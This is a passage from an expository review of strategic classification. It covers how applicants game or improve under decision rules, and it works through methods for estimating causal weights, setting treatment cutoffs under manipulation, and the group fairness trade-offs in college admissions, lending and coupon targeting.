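In all of this work, improvement means a change in an outcome that the decision maker has chosen. One can object that this makes "gaming" just a name for responses the decision maker dislikes. The Texas students who changed high schools for a better class rank were gaming if the chosen outcome is their own college grades, but improving if it is how widely good students are spread across schools. Miller and colleagues accept that the labels often carry a moral judgment, usually that of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule that affects them.

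Once the outcome is fixed, the decision maker's opinion no longer affects whether a response counts as gaming or improvement. Copying homework doesn't teach algebra, whatever the teacher thinks of copying, and an experiment could show this. This is a good answer to the charge that the distinction is arbitrary, and it can also count against the decision maker. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about a child welfare tool that treats a family's use of food stamps or public housing as a sign of risk. A family that gives up food stamps to look safer has not made its child any safer. This is gaming by the causal definition, but the rule is at fault because it gives the family a reason to go without help.

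Someone still has to choose which outcome to use, and decision makers have their own interests in that choice. A lender that measures profit would record an improvement when a borrower starts paying more late fees. The chosen outcome may also be a proxy, as college grades are for learning, and students can raise their grades by taking easier courses. Calling a response an improvement is therefore a factual claim about one named outcome, and people can accept the claim but still object to the choice of outcome.

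## Why does the effect seen in the data differ from the true causal effect?

A decision maker who wants to reward improvement has to know how much each feature affects the outcome, and its own records can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of a college's applicants grew up in comfortable homes. They score 2 on the admissions test and later average 2.6 in college. The other half score 1 and average 2.0. Home background causes both differences, and the test has no effect on college grades. But in the records, grades rise by 0.6 for each extra point on the test, so the college predicts

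college grades = 1.4 + 0.6 × test score.

When the college starts admitting people by this formula, every applicant takes a course that adds one point to their score. Their predicted grades rise by 0.6, but their actual grades don't change.

The figure of 0.6 correctly describes the old applicants, and the college can use it to predict who is likely to do well as long as nobody responds to the rule. But the causal effect, which is how much a student's grades change when their score changes, is zero here. Confounding, the response itself and selection bias can each make the figure in the data differ from the causal effect.

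### Three sources of error

The gap in this example comes from confounding, because home background raises both scores and grades. Refitting the formula on new data doesn't remove the gap. After the course, applicants score 2 and 3 but still average 2.0 and 2.6 in college, so the constant falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and the slope stays at 0.6. The predictions are right again, but the college still can't see that raising a test score has no effect on grades.

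Applicants' responses can create a slope where there was none. Suppose instead that every applicant starts with a score of 1 and the college decides to count the test anyway. Only applicants from comfortable homes can afford the course. They now score 2 while the others still score 1, and the new records show the same slope of 0.6. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by letting a student's background affect both the starting score and how far effort changes it. Responses can also make an existing slope smaller. If only the comfortable half had taken the course in the original example, the scores would have been 1 and 3, and the slope would have fallen to 0.3.

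Selection bias arises because the college learns the grades only of the people it admits. Suppose that motivation raises college grades from 2.0 to 2.6 and is unrelated to test scores, which are either high or low. The applicants divide equally among the four combinations of score and motivation. The college admits everyone who has a high score or who convinces an interviewer that they are motivated. Every low scorer it admits is therefore motivated, and they average 2.6. Only half of the high scorers are motivated, so they average 2.3. A high score therefore appears to lower grades by 0.3. If the college admitted everyone, high and low scorers would both average 2.3.

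### Using changes in the rule as an experiment

Economists often deal with confounding by finding an instrumental variable, which shifts the feature, affects the outcome only through the feature, and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Harris and colleagues realized that the selection rule can serve as an instrument.

In the example of the college with scores of 1 and 2, assume for now that the college learns every applicant's college grade. Applicants want a high predicted grade, and each raises their score by the test's weight. In a year when the test has no weight, the average score is 1.5 and the average college grade is 2.3. In a year when the weight is 1, the average score is 2.5 and the average grade is still 2.3. Dividing the change in the average grade by the change in the average score gives 0 ÷ 1 = 0, the true effect. Comparing high and low scorers within either year would still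 give 0.6.

With several features, the method uses two regressions. The first estimates how much each feature moves when each weight changes, which gives a matrix *Ω*. The second does the same for the outcome, which gives a vector *λ*. The causal weights are *Ω*⁻¹*λ*, the equivalent of the division above. The college has to vary its weights in as many independent ways as there are features to separate the features' effects.

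The method avoids the difficulty that Miller and colleagues identified, because changing the rule is an experiment and can provide causal information that old records lack.

The experiment works only if the college doesn't tailor its rule to the kind of people who are applying that year. The rule must also affect the outcome only through the recorded features. Harris and colleagues give car insurance as a case where this second condition may fail. A driver who wants a lower premium may start driving more carefully in ways the insurer never records. If this reduces accidents, the method overestimates the effect of the recorded features.

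Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants, modeled on records of 1,000 real students. They gave applicants from advantaged backgrounds better scores and better college grades, and set the effect of the SAT on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression still estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised college grades by about 0.05. The instrumental method's estimate approached zero as the number of applicants grew, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of that number. They acknowledge that the zero effect is a contentious assumption. The simulation shows that the method can recover a known answer, but not whether the SAT affects real students' college grades.

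A college that has never varied its rule could add small random changes to its usual weights. Applicants may think it unfair that chance affects the formula they face, so the college would want to keep the changes small, but smaller changes make the estimated effects less precise. In Harris and colleagues' analysis, halving the variance of the weights doubles the guaranteed limit on the error, and the college would need four times as many applicants to bring the limit back down. Their guarantees also assume that effects are linear and that applicants know the rule and respond to it rationally.

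### Why the experiment fails under selection

Now suppose the college has room for only half of its applicants and never learns how the others would have done. When the test has no weight, the college admits people by lottery, and its students average 1.5 on the test and 2.3 in college. When the test has a weight of 1, everyone's test score rises by a point and the college admits the top half. These students all come from comfortable homes, and they score 3 on the test and average 2.6 in college. The average grade is 0.3 higher than under the lottery and the average score is 1.5 higher, so the method estimates an effect of 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, when the true effect is zero.

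The new rule raised the scores, but it also changed who got in. Among admitted students, the rule is therefore related to home background, which makes it invalid as an instrument. Vo and colleagues prove that the method then fails, and that adding admission to the regression as a variable doesn't fix it, because the data still contain only admitted students.

They also isolated the problem by adding selection to Harris and colleagues' simulation. The instrumental method still estimated the true effect correctly when they kept the outcomes of a random quarter of the students in each round, but its estimate converged to a wrong value when they kept the quarter with the highest predicted grades. In their own simulations, the error grew as the college admitted a smaller share of applicants.

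### Why a college that knows the causal weights may not use them

Selection also changes what the decision maker wants. A college that cares about the grades of its own students can raise them by getting applicants to improve or by admitting people who would have done well anyway. Vo and colleagues split the average outcome accordingly:

average grade of admitted students = base performance + improvement.

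Base performance is what the admitted students would have achieved if they had not responded to the rule. Improvement is what their responses add.

Write *θ* for the weights the college announces and *θ*\* for the causal weights. Let the matrix *E* show how much each kind of effort raises each feature, and let *γ* measure how much applicants value a higher prediction. Their best response changes their features by *γEE*′*θ*, which raises their actual grades by *γθ*′*EE*′*θ*\*. For base performance, Vo and colleagues assume a straight-line relationship, *α*′*θ* plus a constant. The list *α* shows how well a weight on each feature picks out people who would have done well regardless. Adding the two parts, the college wants to make

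(*α* + *γEE*′*θ*\*)′*θ*

as large as possible. Larger weights would always help, so the model limits their size by requiring that their squares add up to no more than 1. The best weights then point in the same direction as the term in brackets:

*θ*(best) = (*α* + *γEE*′*θ*\*) ÷ ‖*α* + *γEE*′*θ*\*‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of the list, the square root of its summed squares.

Suppose that the causal weights are 0 for the test and 0.5 for high-school grades, that a unit of effort raises either feature by one unit, and that *γ* is 1. The improvement term is then (0, 0.5). Let *α* be (0.45, 0.1), with the larger value for the test because a high test score is a good sign of a comfortable home. The sum of the two is (0.45, 0.6), and dividing it by its length, 0.75, gives the best weights, which are 0.6 for the test and 0.8 for high-school grades. The table compares them with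 the weights that would maximize each part alone, leaving out the constant.

| Aim of the rule | Weight on test | Weight on high-school grades | Base performance | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most improvement | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Best selection | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Best average grade | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The college gives the test a substantial weight even though it knows the test has no effect. Its students' average grade is 0.15 higher than under the rule that encourages the most improvement, but applicants improve by 0.1 less. An applicant with good high-school grades and a poor test score may lose a place that they would have received under the causal weights. Vo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set conditions on the weights to limit such losses.

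The weights that best encourage improvement differ from the causal weights, because effort moves some features further than others. Suppose that two features have causal weights of 0.4 and 0.9, and that a unit of effort moves the first feature by two units and the second by one. The weights that produce the most improvement are about 0.87 and 0.49, which reverses their order. The first feature's weight rises so much because applicants put more effort into the easier feature and each unit of effort changes it more. Strategy-robust rules shift weight away from features that are easy to change, because their designers treat every change as gaming. But when changing a feature improves the outcome, being easy to change is a reason to give it more weight.

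The conflict disappears if *α* points in the same direction as the improvement term. The same rule then picks the best people and gives them the best incentives. In Vo and colleagues' main simulation, the conflict was small. The college's students averaged a grade of 2.530 under its best weights and 2.511 under the causal weights, with standard errors of 0.006. When a second college competed for the same students, the advantage of the best weights was again about 0.02, less than the standard errors of nearly 0.03. The size of the conflict in real admissions is unknown.

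### Comparing the same kind of people twice

Vo and colleagues' own method for estimating causal weights is called mean-shift linear regression. It uses only the outcomes of admitted students, and it works by changing how hard applicants try without changing which applicants get in:

1. The college announces a set of weights, ranks applicants by their weighted total and admits them by rank, for example by taking the top half.
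2. In another round it multiplies every weight by the same positive number, such as 2, and again admits by rank.
3. It subtracts the average features and average grades of the students it admitted in one round from those in the other.
4. It repeats this with other sets of weights, and regresses the differences in grades on the differences in features.

If everyone responds alike, each applicant's features rise by the same amounts, so the ranking depends only on the features they started with. Multiplying all the weights by 2 doesn't change that ranking. The college therefore admits the same kind of people in both rounds, and the contribution of their backgrounds cancels when the college subtracts one round's average from the other's.

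In the running example, when the weight was 1, the college admitted students who scored 3 and had average grades of 2.6. When the weight is 2, applicants score either 3 or 4. The top half, who score 4, again come from comfortable homes and have average grades of 2.6. Admitted students' scores have risen by 1 but their grades haven't changed, so the estimated effect is 0, which matches the true effect.

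The college must admit by rank to get correct estimates. If it had used a fixed cutoff of 3, the higher weight would have let everyone in. Its students' average score would have risen from 3 to 3.5 and their average grade would have fallen from 2.6 to 2.3, so the college would have wrongly concluded that each point on the test lowers grades by 0.6. Once it has its estimates, the college can return to another kind of rule.

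Each pair of rounds gives one equation, so a rule with two features needs at least two pairs. A college that changed its weights once a year would need four years of admissions, and would then have to wait for the last group's grades. If its applicants changed for other reasons in the meantime, the college would no longer be comparing the same kind of people. A lender that makes small, short-term loans could finish much sooner.

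In Vo and colleagues' simulations, advantaged applicants started with an average SAT score of 1,000, compared with 800 for disadvantaged applicants, and had hidden advantages worth about one extra grade point in college. The college admitted the top half. Ordinary regression and the instrumental method remained biased however many rounds the simulations ran. The mean-shift estimates approached the true weights and stayed accurate when the college became more selective.

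### Why rival colleges spoil each other's estimates

A college can keep its own ranking of applicants fixed and still enroll different students because a rival changes its rule. Suppose the college makes offers to 100 applicants. Because of their backgrounds, the 50 from comfortable homes will average 2.6 and the other 50 will average 2.0. In the first round they all enroll, and the average is 2.3. In the second, the college doubles its weights, which leaves its ranking unchanged, and makes offers to the same kind of people. But the rival now makes offers to the 50 with comfortable backgrounds, and 25 of them go there. The first college enrolls the other 25, along with the 50 who average 2.0, so its average falls to 2.2. If test scores rose by a point between the rounds, the college would wrongly attribute the fall of 0.1 to the higher scores, when the rival's new rule caused it.

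Applicants also work toward both colleges' rules at once, so neither college controls how their features change. Each college misestimates the causal effect because it can't see how its rival has changed the mix of backgrounds among the college's own students. The feature changes alone would not distort the estimate, since each college sees the features its students end up with.

Vo and colleagues propose a cooperative protocol as a remedy. All the colleges admit by rank and rescale their weights in the same pair of rounds. They can use different weights and multiply them by different numbers, and they don't need to share student records. Every college's ranking stays the same, so each kind of applicant receives the same offers in both rounds. If people with the same offers choose among them in the same way each time, each college also enrolls the same mix of students.

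In a simulation with two colleges, both recovered the true effect of high-school grades when they rescaled together, but their estimates were biased when they rescaled at different times. Vo and colleagues then simulated three colleges for 100 rounds. The third college's errors were much larger when only the other two coordinated than when all three did. The other two colleges' estimates also became more accurate when the third joined them, so coordination among only some of the competitors was not enough.

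### What if applicants respond differently?

Mean-shift regression relies on everyone responding alike. Suppose one applicant starts with a score of 3 and gains 1 point for each unit of weight on the test, while another starts at 1.5 and gains 2. With a weight of 1, they score 4 and 3.5. With a weight of 2, they score 5 and 5.5, so doubling the weight has changed who gets in, and the backgrounds no longer cancel. The same thing can happen if effort raises all applicants' scores equally but some want a place at a particular college more than others do.

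Real people differ, as they did in the Nairobi experiment, and Podimata says that assuming identical agents is often unrealistic. Vo and colleagues tested their method by making the effect of effort vary randomly across simulated applicants, in a pattern that depended on their background. The estimates got worse as the variation grew, but were no worse than those of ordinary regression or the instrumental method. The same happened when they replaced the straight-line relationship between effort and features with one that levels off. A decision maker therefore risks little by choosing this method over the other two, but can't count on it to give the right answer.

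The method also assumes that applicants want a high predicted grade for its own sake. If the college admits by rank, doubling every weight doesn't change anyone's chance of getting in with a given record. An applicant who cares only about getting a place then has no reason to work harder, so the features might not change and the college would learn nothing. The method fits better when the prediction itself matters to applicants, for example because it determines the size of a scholarship.

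More recent work handles differences between people by changing when they learn about the rule. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, point out that two people who start with different features can end up with the same ones, and a bank that sees only the final features can't tell them apart. In their model, people apply before they know the rule, so the bank records their original features. The bank then gives rejected applicants at least two recommended changes and the chance of approval each would bring.

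People's choices show how hard they find it to change. Suppose that a rejected applicant has a 20% chance of approval if she reapplies without changing anything. One recommendation would raise this to 50% and has a difficulty of 1, and another would raise it to 70% and has a difficulty of 3. If she values approval at 1 and subtracts *a* for each unit of difficulty, her three options are worth 0.2, 0.5 − *a* and 0.7 − 3*a*. If she chooses the 50% option, *a* must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. From many such choices, the bank can estimate how *a* varies across its customers and use this to predict how they would respond to a rule it has never used.

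This method accounts for unequal responses, but the bank must already know how difficult each change is relative to the others, and applicants must consider only the changes the bank recommends. It also assumes that no hidden factor affects both people's features and their outcomes. Mean-shift regression can handle such confounding, but it doesn't account for unequal responses.

### Would competitors coordinate?

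In the simulation with three colleges, all of them get better estimates of the causal weights when the last one joins the coordination, but these estimates may be of little use to a college. If it only wants the highest average grade among its own students, it can vary its weights while its rivals keep theirs fixed, record how the average changes, and move toward whatever works best. Vo and colleagues show that an ordinary regression of this kind finds the college's best weights without separating base performance from improvement. In their single-college simulation, the causal weights gave the college no higher an average than the biased weights from ordinary regression.

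The causal weights matter more to applicants and to anyone who wants the rule to reward real improvement, so Vo and colleagues assign the protocol to a "benevolent regulator" instead of expecting colleges to adopt it. Even a regulator would find the protocol hard to carry out, because the regulator would have to include every college that applicants seriously consider, make them all admit by rank, and have them rescale their weights at the same time over many rounds. A few departments of one university could probably manage this, but thousands of employers with separate hiring schedules could not. Competing lenders that agreed on when to change their rules might attract scrutiny from competition authorities.

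### People who never apply

All of these methods assume that the rule doesn't affect who applies, but it can. Suppose the college learns how every applicant does, and a heavier weight on the test discourages half of the applicants from less comfortable homes. For every 50 applicants who will average 2.6, there are then 25 who will average 2.0, instead of 50, so the overall average rises from 2.3 to 2.4. An analyst who used the change of rule as an instrument would attribute part of this rise to the test. Mean-shift regression would have the same problem if doubling the weights discouraged some people from applying.

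Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, study this choice in a model of hiring. A firm screens applicants with a classifier, gives those who pass a trial period, and hires the ones who turn out to be qualified. Being hired is worth 1 to an applicant, and the time and effort they spend on the trial are worth *c*. People don't know whether they will pass the screening or the trial. They know only the classifier's precision, which the firm publishes for each group of applicants, such as people with the same occupation. Precision is the share of those who passed the screening who were qualified.

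An applicant who fails the screening loses nothing in this model. One who passes pays *c* and has a chance of being hired equal to the precision for her group. So people apply if

precision for their group ≥ *c*.

If the trial costs 0.7, a group with a precision of 0.8 applies, but a group with a precision of 0.6, including its qualified members, does not.

The firm can use this to choose its applicants. Suppose 40% of a group is qualified. If the classifier passes every member of the group, its precision for them is 0.4, so none of them will accept a trial that costs 0.7. The firm has kept the whole group out by making the screening easier. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the classifier can treat each group separately and every group has a share of qualified people below *c*, the most accurate classifier leaves only one group applying, the one whose members the firm can classify most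 accurately. Training a classifier to be accurate on the people who apply can produce this result even if the firm doesn't intend it.

The test used two public datasets and simulated decisions about whether to apply. The table gives averages at a trial cost of 0.7 for one of these datasets, which divides people into four racial groups.

| Classifier | Accuracy on those who apply | Groups that apply, out of 4 |
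|---|---|---|
| Ignores the decision to apply | 85.2% | 3.0 |
| Anticipates it | 91.1% | 1.1 |
| Anticipates it, without using race | 86.0% | 2.5 |
| Anticipates it, with similar pass rates for all groups | 86.5% | 0.6 |

The second classifier would look best in the firm's records, because the people it deterred from applying don't appear there. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a classifier can look fair for the same reason, when it deters the groups it would have treated unfairly.

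If the firm has to pass the same share of every group, it can no longer pick out individual groups. A group's precision then equals the overall precision multiplied by

share qualified in the group ÷ share qualified overall.

Groups therefore apply in order of how many of their members are qualified, and the firm controls only how far down the list applications go. A subsidy that lowers the cost of the trial for one group can move it up the list. The last row of the table shows that this doesn't guarantee more applications, because the firm may still set its classifier so that the group doesn't apply.

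These results depend on the model's assumption that everyone in a group relies on the same published figure. A real applicant who knows that she is good at the job may apply whatever the figure for her group. The model also assumes that the firm loses nothing when qualified people don't apply, which Horowitz and colleagues defend for markets with many more good candidates than places. An employer that struggles to fill its vacancies would have a strong reason not to discourage qualified people.

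## Who should receive a treatment when eligibility can be gamed?

A lender or a college looks for applicants who will do well. An agency that runs a support program looks for applicants whom the program will help, who may be different people. Credit-builder loans, an American product for people with poor or short credit records, show the difference. The St. Louis Community Credit Union puts the $600 it lends in a restricted savings account instead of giving it to the borrower at the start. The borrower pays about $54 a month for a year, and each payment releases $50. The credit union reports these to the credit bureaus as ordinary loan payments, so paying on time builds a record.

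*Credit building or credit crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial that enrolled more than 1,500 of the credit union's members in 2014 and 2015. Some members could take out the loan in the usual way, while staff told others to complete an online course first, which discouraged many of them from borrowing. On average, the loan had no effect on credit scores. But after six months, it had raised scores by an estimated 15 points (standard error 7) among the third of members with the least installment borrowing at the start. It had lowered them by an estimated 17 points (standard error 6) among the third with the most, probably because the extra payments made them fall behind on their other loans.

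Among the members who faced no extra step, scores rose 11 points more for those who took the loan than for those who didn't. Since the average effect of the loan was zero, Burke and colleagues conclude that these borrowers were already improving. An agency that picked people whose scores were likely to rise would therefore pick many people the loan doesn't help.

### The usual rule

Economists call anything whose effect they want to measure a treatment, whether it is a loan, a course or a coupon. Let *Y*(1) be a person's outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) their outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but a trial can estimate the average difference among people with the same features *x*. This is the conditional average treatment effect:

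*τ*(*x*) = average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) among people with features *x*.

If features are fixed and there is room for everyone, the total gain is largest when the agency treats everyone whose *τ*(*x*) is zero or more.

Many agencies instead treat the people at highest risk of a bad outcome. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) attributes this partly to a lack of data, since predicting who will benefit takes more data than predicting who is at risk. In its simulations with more accurate estimates of the treatment's effects, choosing people by estimated effect gave better results than choosing them by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people however little they gained.

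Burke and colleagues suggest that providers could screen applicants by their existing installment loans. The St. Louis credit union doesn't check applicants' credit reports for this loan, so if it only asked about debts, an applicant could leave one out. The loan would probably still hurt her, but she might want it because she is overconfident about keeping up the payments, one of the explanations Burke and colleagues consider.

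### The manipulation gap

*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) models cases where people can change their records without changing how the treatment would affect them. Bong's example is a subsidized credit-building program that an agency offers to the people it expects to benefit. An applicant can improve her credit file by becoming an authorized user of someone else's credit card, which may not change her own finances.

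Young adults gained about 30 points on their credit scores from being authorized users on relatives' cards, according to an analysis of 16 years of credit data reported by Money (2026). They were later more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had started with the same score without such help. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that scoring companies couldn't easily ignore these accounts because federal rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, and the credit bureaus' data generally didn't show which authorized users were spouses.

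In Bong's model a place in the program is worth 1 to every applicant, so people who don't qualify will change their record if they can do it at a cost of 1 or less. People who already qualify get in whether or not anyone games the rule, and people who can't afford to change their record stay out either way. Gaming therefore affects the program's total benefit only through the people who get in by changing their record:

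total gain with gaming − total gain without it = sum of *τ*(*x*) over people who get in only by changing their record.

Bong calls this the manipulation-gap identity. The gap can be positive or negative, depending on the cutoff. Suppose the program's effects on credit scores are spread evenly between −20 and 20 points, and applicants can inflate their predicted effect by up to 8 points. The table shows the average gain over all applicants, counting those who stay out of the program as zero.

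| Announced cutoff | True effects for people who game their way in | Average gain without gaming | Average gain with gaming | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 to 0 | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −4 to 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | +0.8 |

When the cutoff is zero, as is usual, gaming can only do harm, because the treatment has a negative effect on everyone below the cutoff. A cutoff of 8 would wrongly exclude some people if no one gamed it, and those are exactly the people gaming lets in.

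### Raising the cutoff

Bong derives the right increase for the case where the treatment effect is a linear score, *τ*(*x*) = *β*′*x* + *δ*, and moving a record by a distance *d* costs ½*λd*². Since a place is worth 1, nobody moves further than √(2/*λ*). Each unit of distance, in the most useful direction, raises the score by ‖*β*‖, the length of the list of weights. The most that anyone can raise their score is therefore

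*ρ* = ‖*β*‖ √(2/*λ*),

which Bong calls the manipulation buffer. If the agency announces a cutoff of *k*, the effective cutoff is *k* − *ρ*. Announcing *k* = *ρ* brings the effective cutoff back to zero, so exactly the right people get in. In the table's example, *ρ* is 8.

Bong's total leaves out the social burden on qualified applicants. At a cutoff of 8, those with a true effect between 0 and 8 spend an average of a third of what a place is worth to them to change their records.

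### One cutoff for groups with different costs

The correction no longer works perfectly when some groups find it harder to change their records. Suppose one group has a buffer of 0.90 and a second group, which finds it harder, has a buffer of 0.35. A common cutoff of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the program would harm. But the effective cutoff for the second group is then 0.55, which excludes members with a positive effect below 0.55. A common cutoff of 0.35 would be right for the second group but would admit members of the first with effects as low as −0.55. At the midpoint, 0.625, the effective cutoffs are −0.275 and 0.275, and no common cutoff can bring both closer to zero.

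The agency therefore has to choose an aim, and Bong compares three. The welfare cutoff maximizes the total gain. The safe cutoff is the lowest one that keeps out everyone with a negative effect, so it equals the largest buffer. The third cutoff minimizes the largest group regret, which is how far a group's average gain falls short of what it would be if exactly the right members got in.

He simulated these choices with three groups, which made up 60%, 25% and 15% of applicants and had buffers of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The agency knew the buffers but had to estimate the treatment effects from data.

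| Rule | Cutoff | Average gain | Loss from harmful treatment | Loss from missed benefits | Largest group regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| Welfare | 0.773 | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Safety | 0.901 | 0.283 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Group regret | 0.625 | 0.277 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Separate cutoff for each group | – | 0.297 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

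Each of the three common cutoffs removes at least 85% of the loss that gaming causes under the uncorrected rule. The agency's choice among them hardly changes the total gain, but it does change how that gain is distributed. Moving from the welfare cutoff to the safe one lowers the average gain by only 0.002, while the largest group regret rises by about two-thirds. The cutoff that best limits group regret admits more people whom the program harms. Separate cutoffs for each group nearly remove this conflict, though Bong notes that the law or an institution's own rules may not allow them.

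A safe cutoff protects people only from the effects of gaming. If the agency wrongly estimates that the program helps someone, raising the cutoff by the buffer won't keep them out. The St. Louis estimates had standard errors of 6 and 7 points for whole thirds of the sample, so such errors would be common.

The agency may also have to estimate the buffers. If an applicant who starts 0.6 below the cutoff gets in, her group's buffer is at least 0.6, and if another member who starts 0.8 below it doesn't get in, the buffer is less than 0.8. In a second simulation, Bong used the middle of such ranges, and the loss from harmful treatment fell from 0.128 to 0.004. Using the top of each range reduced that loss to 0.0004 but nearly doubled the loss from missed benefits. These ranges apply only to the score people were responding to when the agency collected the data, and only if everyone in a group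 has the same limit, whereas people in the Nairobi experiment differed a good deal.

### When a lottery beats a cutoff

Raising the cutoff works in Bong's model because the people whom the program helps can game it too. Sometimes only people who shouldn't be treated respond. Munro (2020), in *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents*, gives the example of an online store that makes $10 on each sale and could offer a half-price coupon. Half of its customers buy anyway, so the store loses $5 on each of them if it gives them a coupon. The other half never buy without a coupon but buy three times out of four with one, so the store earns an average of $3.75 from each of them if it gives them a coupon.

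The store can't tell these customers apart, but the reluctant ones leave the product in their online cart for a while. If the store sends coupons to people who do this, some of the others will do it too. Munro cites research which found that Alibaba customers left more items in their carts after a promotion targeted people who had done so.

Suppose the store gives a coupon with probability *p* to everyone who waits. The coupon saves a customer $5, so the chance of one is worth 5*p* dollars. Munro assumes that the nuisance of waiting is worth anything from $0 to $10 to the customers who would buy anyway, spread evenly, so a share *p*/2 of them wait. The store's average profit per customer is then

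5 + 1.875*p* − 1.25*p*².

A guaranteed coupon brings in $5.625, while a 75% chance of one brings in $5.703, the maximum. Lowering the probability *p* reduces the benefit from reluctant buyers in proportion, but the loss from gaming falls faster, because fewer people game the rule and a smaller share of them receive a coupon.

The improvement is only 1.4%, and it reduces customers' average benefit by at least a quarter. In a version with a continuous measure of shopping behavior, profit was $5.72 when nobody gamed the rule and $5.49 when people did. The best rule Munro found, in which the chance of a coupon rises gradually with the measure, raised the $5.49 to $5.55.

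Randomizing doesn't always help. *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (Munro, 2022), another version of the paper, gives a test for cases where the record has only two possible values. If the people who are just willing to change their record under the cutoff rule would benefit on average, that rule passes the basic conditions for being the best one. In Munro's example, a firm offers an upgrade to customers who complete a training course. The only customers who take the course to get the offer are the advanced ones the firm wants, so the firm should make the offer to everyone who completes it. A lottery also couldn't improve on Bong's corrected cutoff when costs are equal, because that cutoff already lets in exactly the right people.

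### Why a lottery is hard to defend

A lottery treats people with identical records differently. In a credit-building program with a 75% chance of admission, the agency would turn away a quarter of the eligible people it could help, including those who never gamed anything, to discourage others from gaming. Applicants may accept a lottery when there are too few places, but in Munro's model there is room for everyone, so the agency couldn't give that reason. Some jurisdictions also prohibit the use of chance in college admissions, according to *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020).

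That paper also proves that, in many natural cases, a randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule is unstable, because the decision maker would rather change it once people have responded. The coupon example has the same problem. With a 75% chance of a coupon, customers who leave a product in the cart are worth an average of $1.36 more to the store if they get one, so the store is tempted to send one to all of them. If customers expect this, the lottery no longer deters them from waiting for a coupon, and more of them will wait.

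### Learning the rule by trying it

An ordinary trial that assigns coupons at random shows how coupons affect people as they behave now. It doesn't show how they would behave if waiting earned them a coupon. Munro's solution is to experiment with the rule itself:

1. The planner announces a probability of treatment for each possible record, and everyone in that period faces the same rule.
2. People respond, and the planner measures the average outcome.
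3. A statistical model uses all the results so far to estimate the average outcome under every other set of probabilities, and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. The planner next tries a rule for which the estimate is high or very uncertain, and repeats the process.

The method, a form of Bayesian optimization, needs only the average outcome to change smoothly as the probabilities change, not a theory of how people respond. The average shortfall from the best rule then shrinks toward zero. But the planner tries one rule at a time, so it could mistake a seasonal change in sales for an effect of the rule. People also need time to learn each new rule before the planner measures the outcome.

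Munro tested part of this on Mechanical Turk, with 316 people in each of two waves. When he offered a $1 bonus for solving an equation, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 60% overall, and from 29% to 48% among people who didn't like math. He then simulated a planner who wants to treat only people who like math but can see only who solved the equation. The best rule treated 66% of those who solved it, and in the simulation the method quickly came close to that rule with 2,000 people in each period. The evidence that the method can learn from people's responses therefore comes from simulation.

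### What both models leave out

Neither model limits the number of places. When places are scarce, one applicant's gaming can push another out, and the cutoff depends on how everyone responds. Sahoo and Wager study this case in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (2022). They prove that with many applicants the cutoff under a given rule settles near a predictable level, and they use this to estimate how a small change in the rule would affect the total gain. They tested the method in simulations, one of which used data from an American education survey that began in 1988.

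Bong and Munro also judge a rule by the decision maker's aims, so the effort applicants spend on gaming doesn't count against it. Bong further assumes that the estimated effects are free of confounding. Both analyses treat the treatment's effect on each person as fixed, but Munro's experiment doesn't need this assumption because it relies only on the outcomes each rule produces. The assumption matters when people can qualify by changing their real circumstances. If a credit union offered credit-builder loans only to people without other installment debt, some applicants might pay off a car loan to qualify. They would then have one less payment to fall behind on, and the loan might help them after all, but Bong's correction would still treat them as people the loan harms.

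## Which groups lose, and do fairness requirements survive the response?

Bong found that no common treatment cutoff suits every group when some groups find it harder to change their records. A lender has the same problem. In the earlier example, people with true scores of 0.6 or above were qualified, a loan was worth 1, and raising a score by *d* cost 5*d*, so nobody raised theirs by more than 0.2. A second group might have the same spread of true scores but a cost of 10*d*, so that its members could raise their scores by only 0.1, perhaps because they have less free time or nobody to advise them.

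A cutoff of 0.8 is right for the first group, but applicants from the second group need a true score of 0.7 to reach it. The lender therefore rejects 10 qualified people in every 100 applicants from the second group. A cutoff of 0.7 removes this error, but it lets in everyone from the first group with a true score of 0.5 or above, including 10 unqualified people in every 100 applicants from that group.

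| Announced cutoff | Mistakes per 100 in the first group | Mistakes per 100 in the second group | Social burden, first group | Social burden, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 unqualified accepted | 10 unqualified accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 unqualified accepted | None | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | None | 10 qualified rejected | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Between 0.7 and 0.8, a higher cutoff replaces mistakes about the first group with mistakes about the second, so the best choice depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If the first group makes up 80% of applicants, a cutoff of 0.8 causes 2 mistakes in every 100 applicants, and a cutoff of 0.7 causes 8. A lender that wants the fewest mistakes will choose 0.8, and all of its mistakes will be rejections of qualified people from the smaller group.

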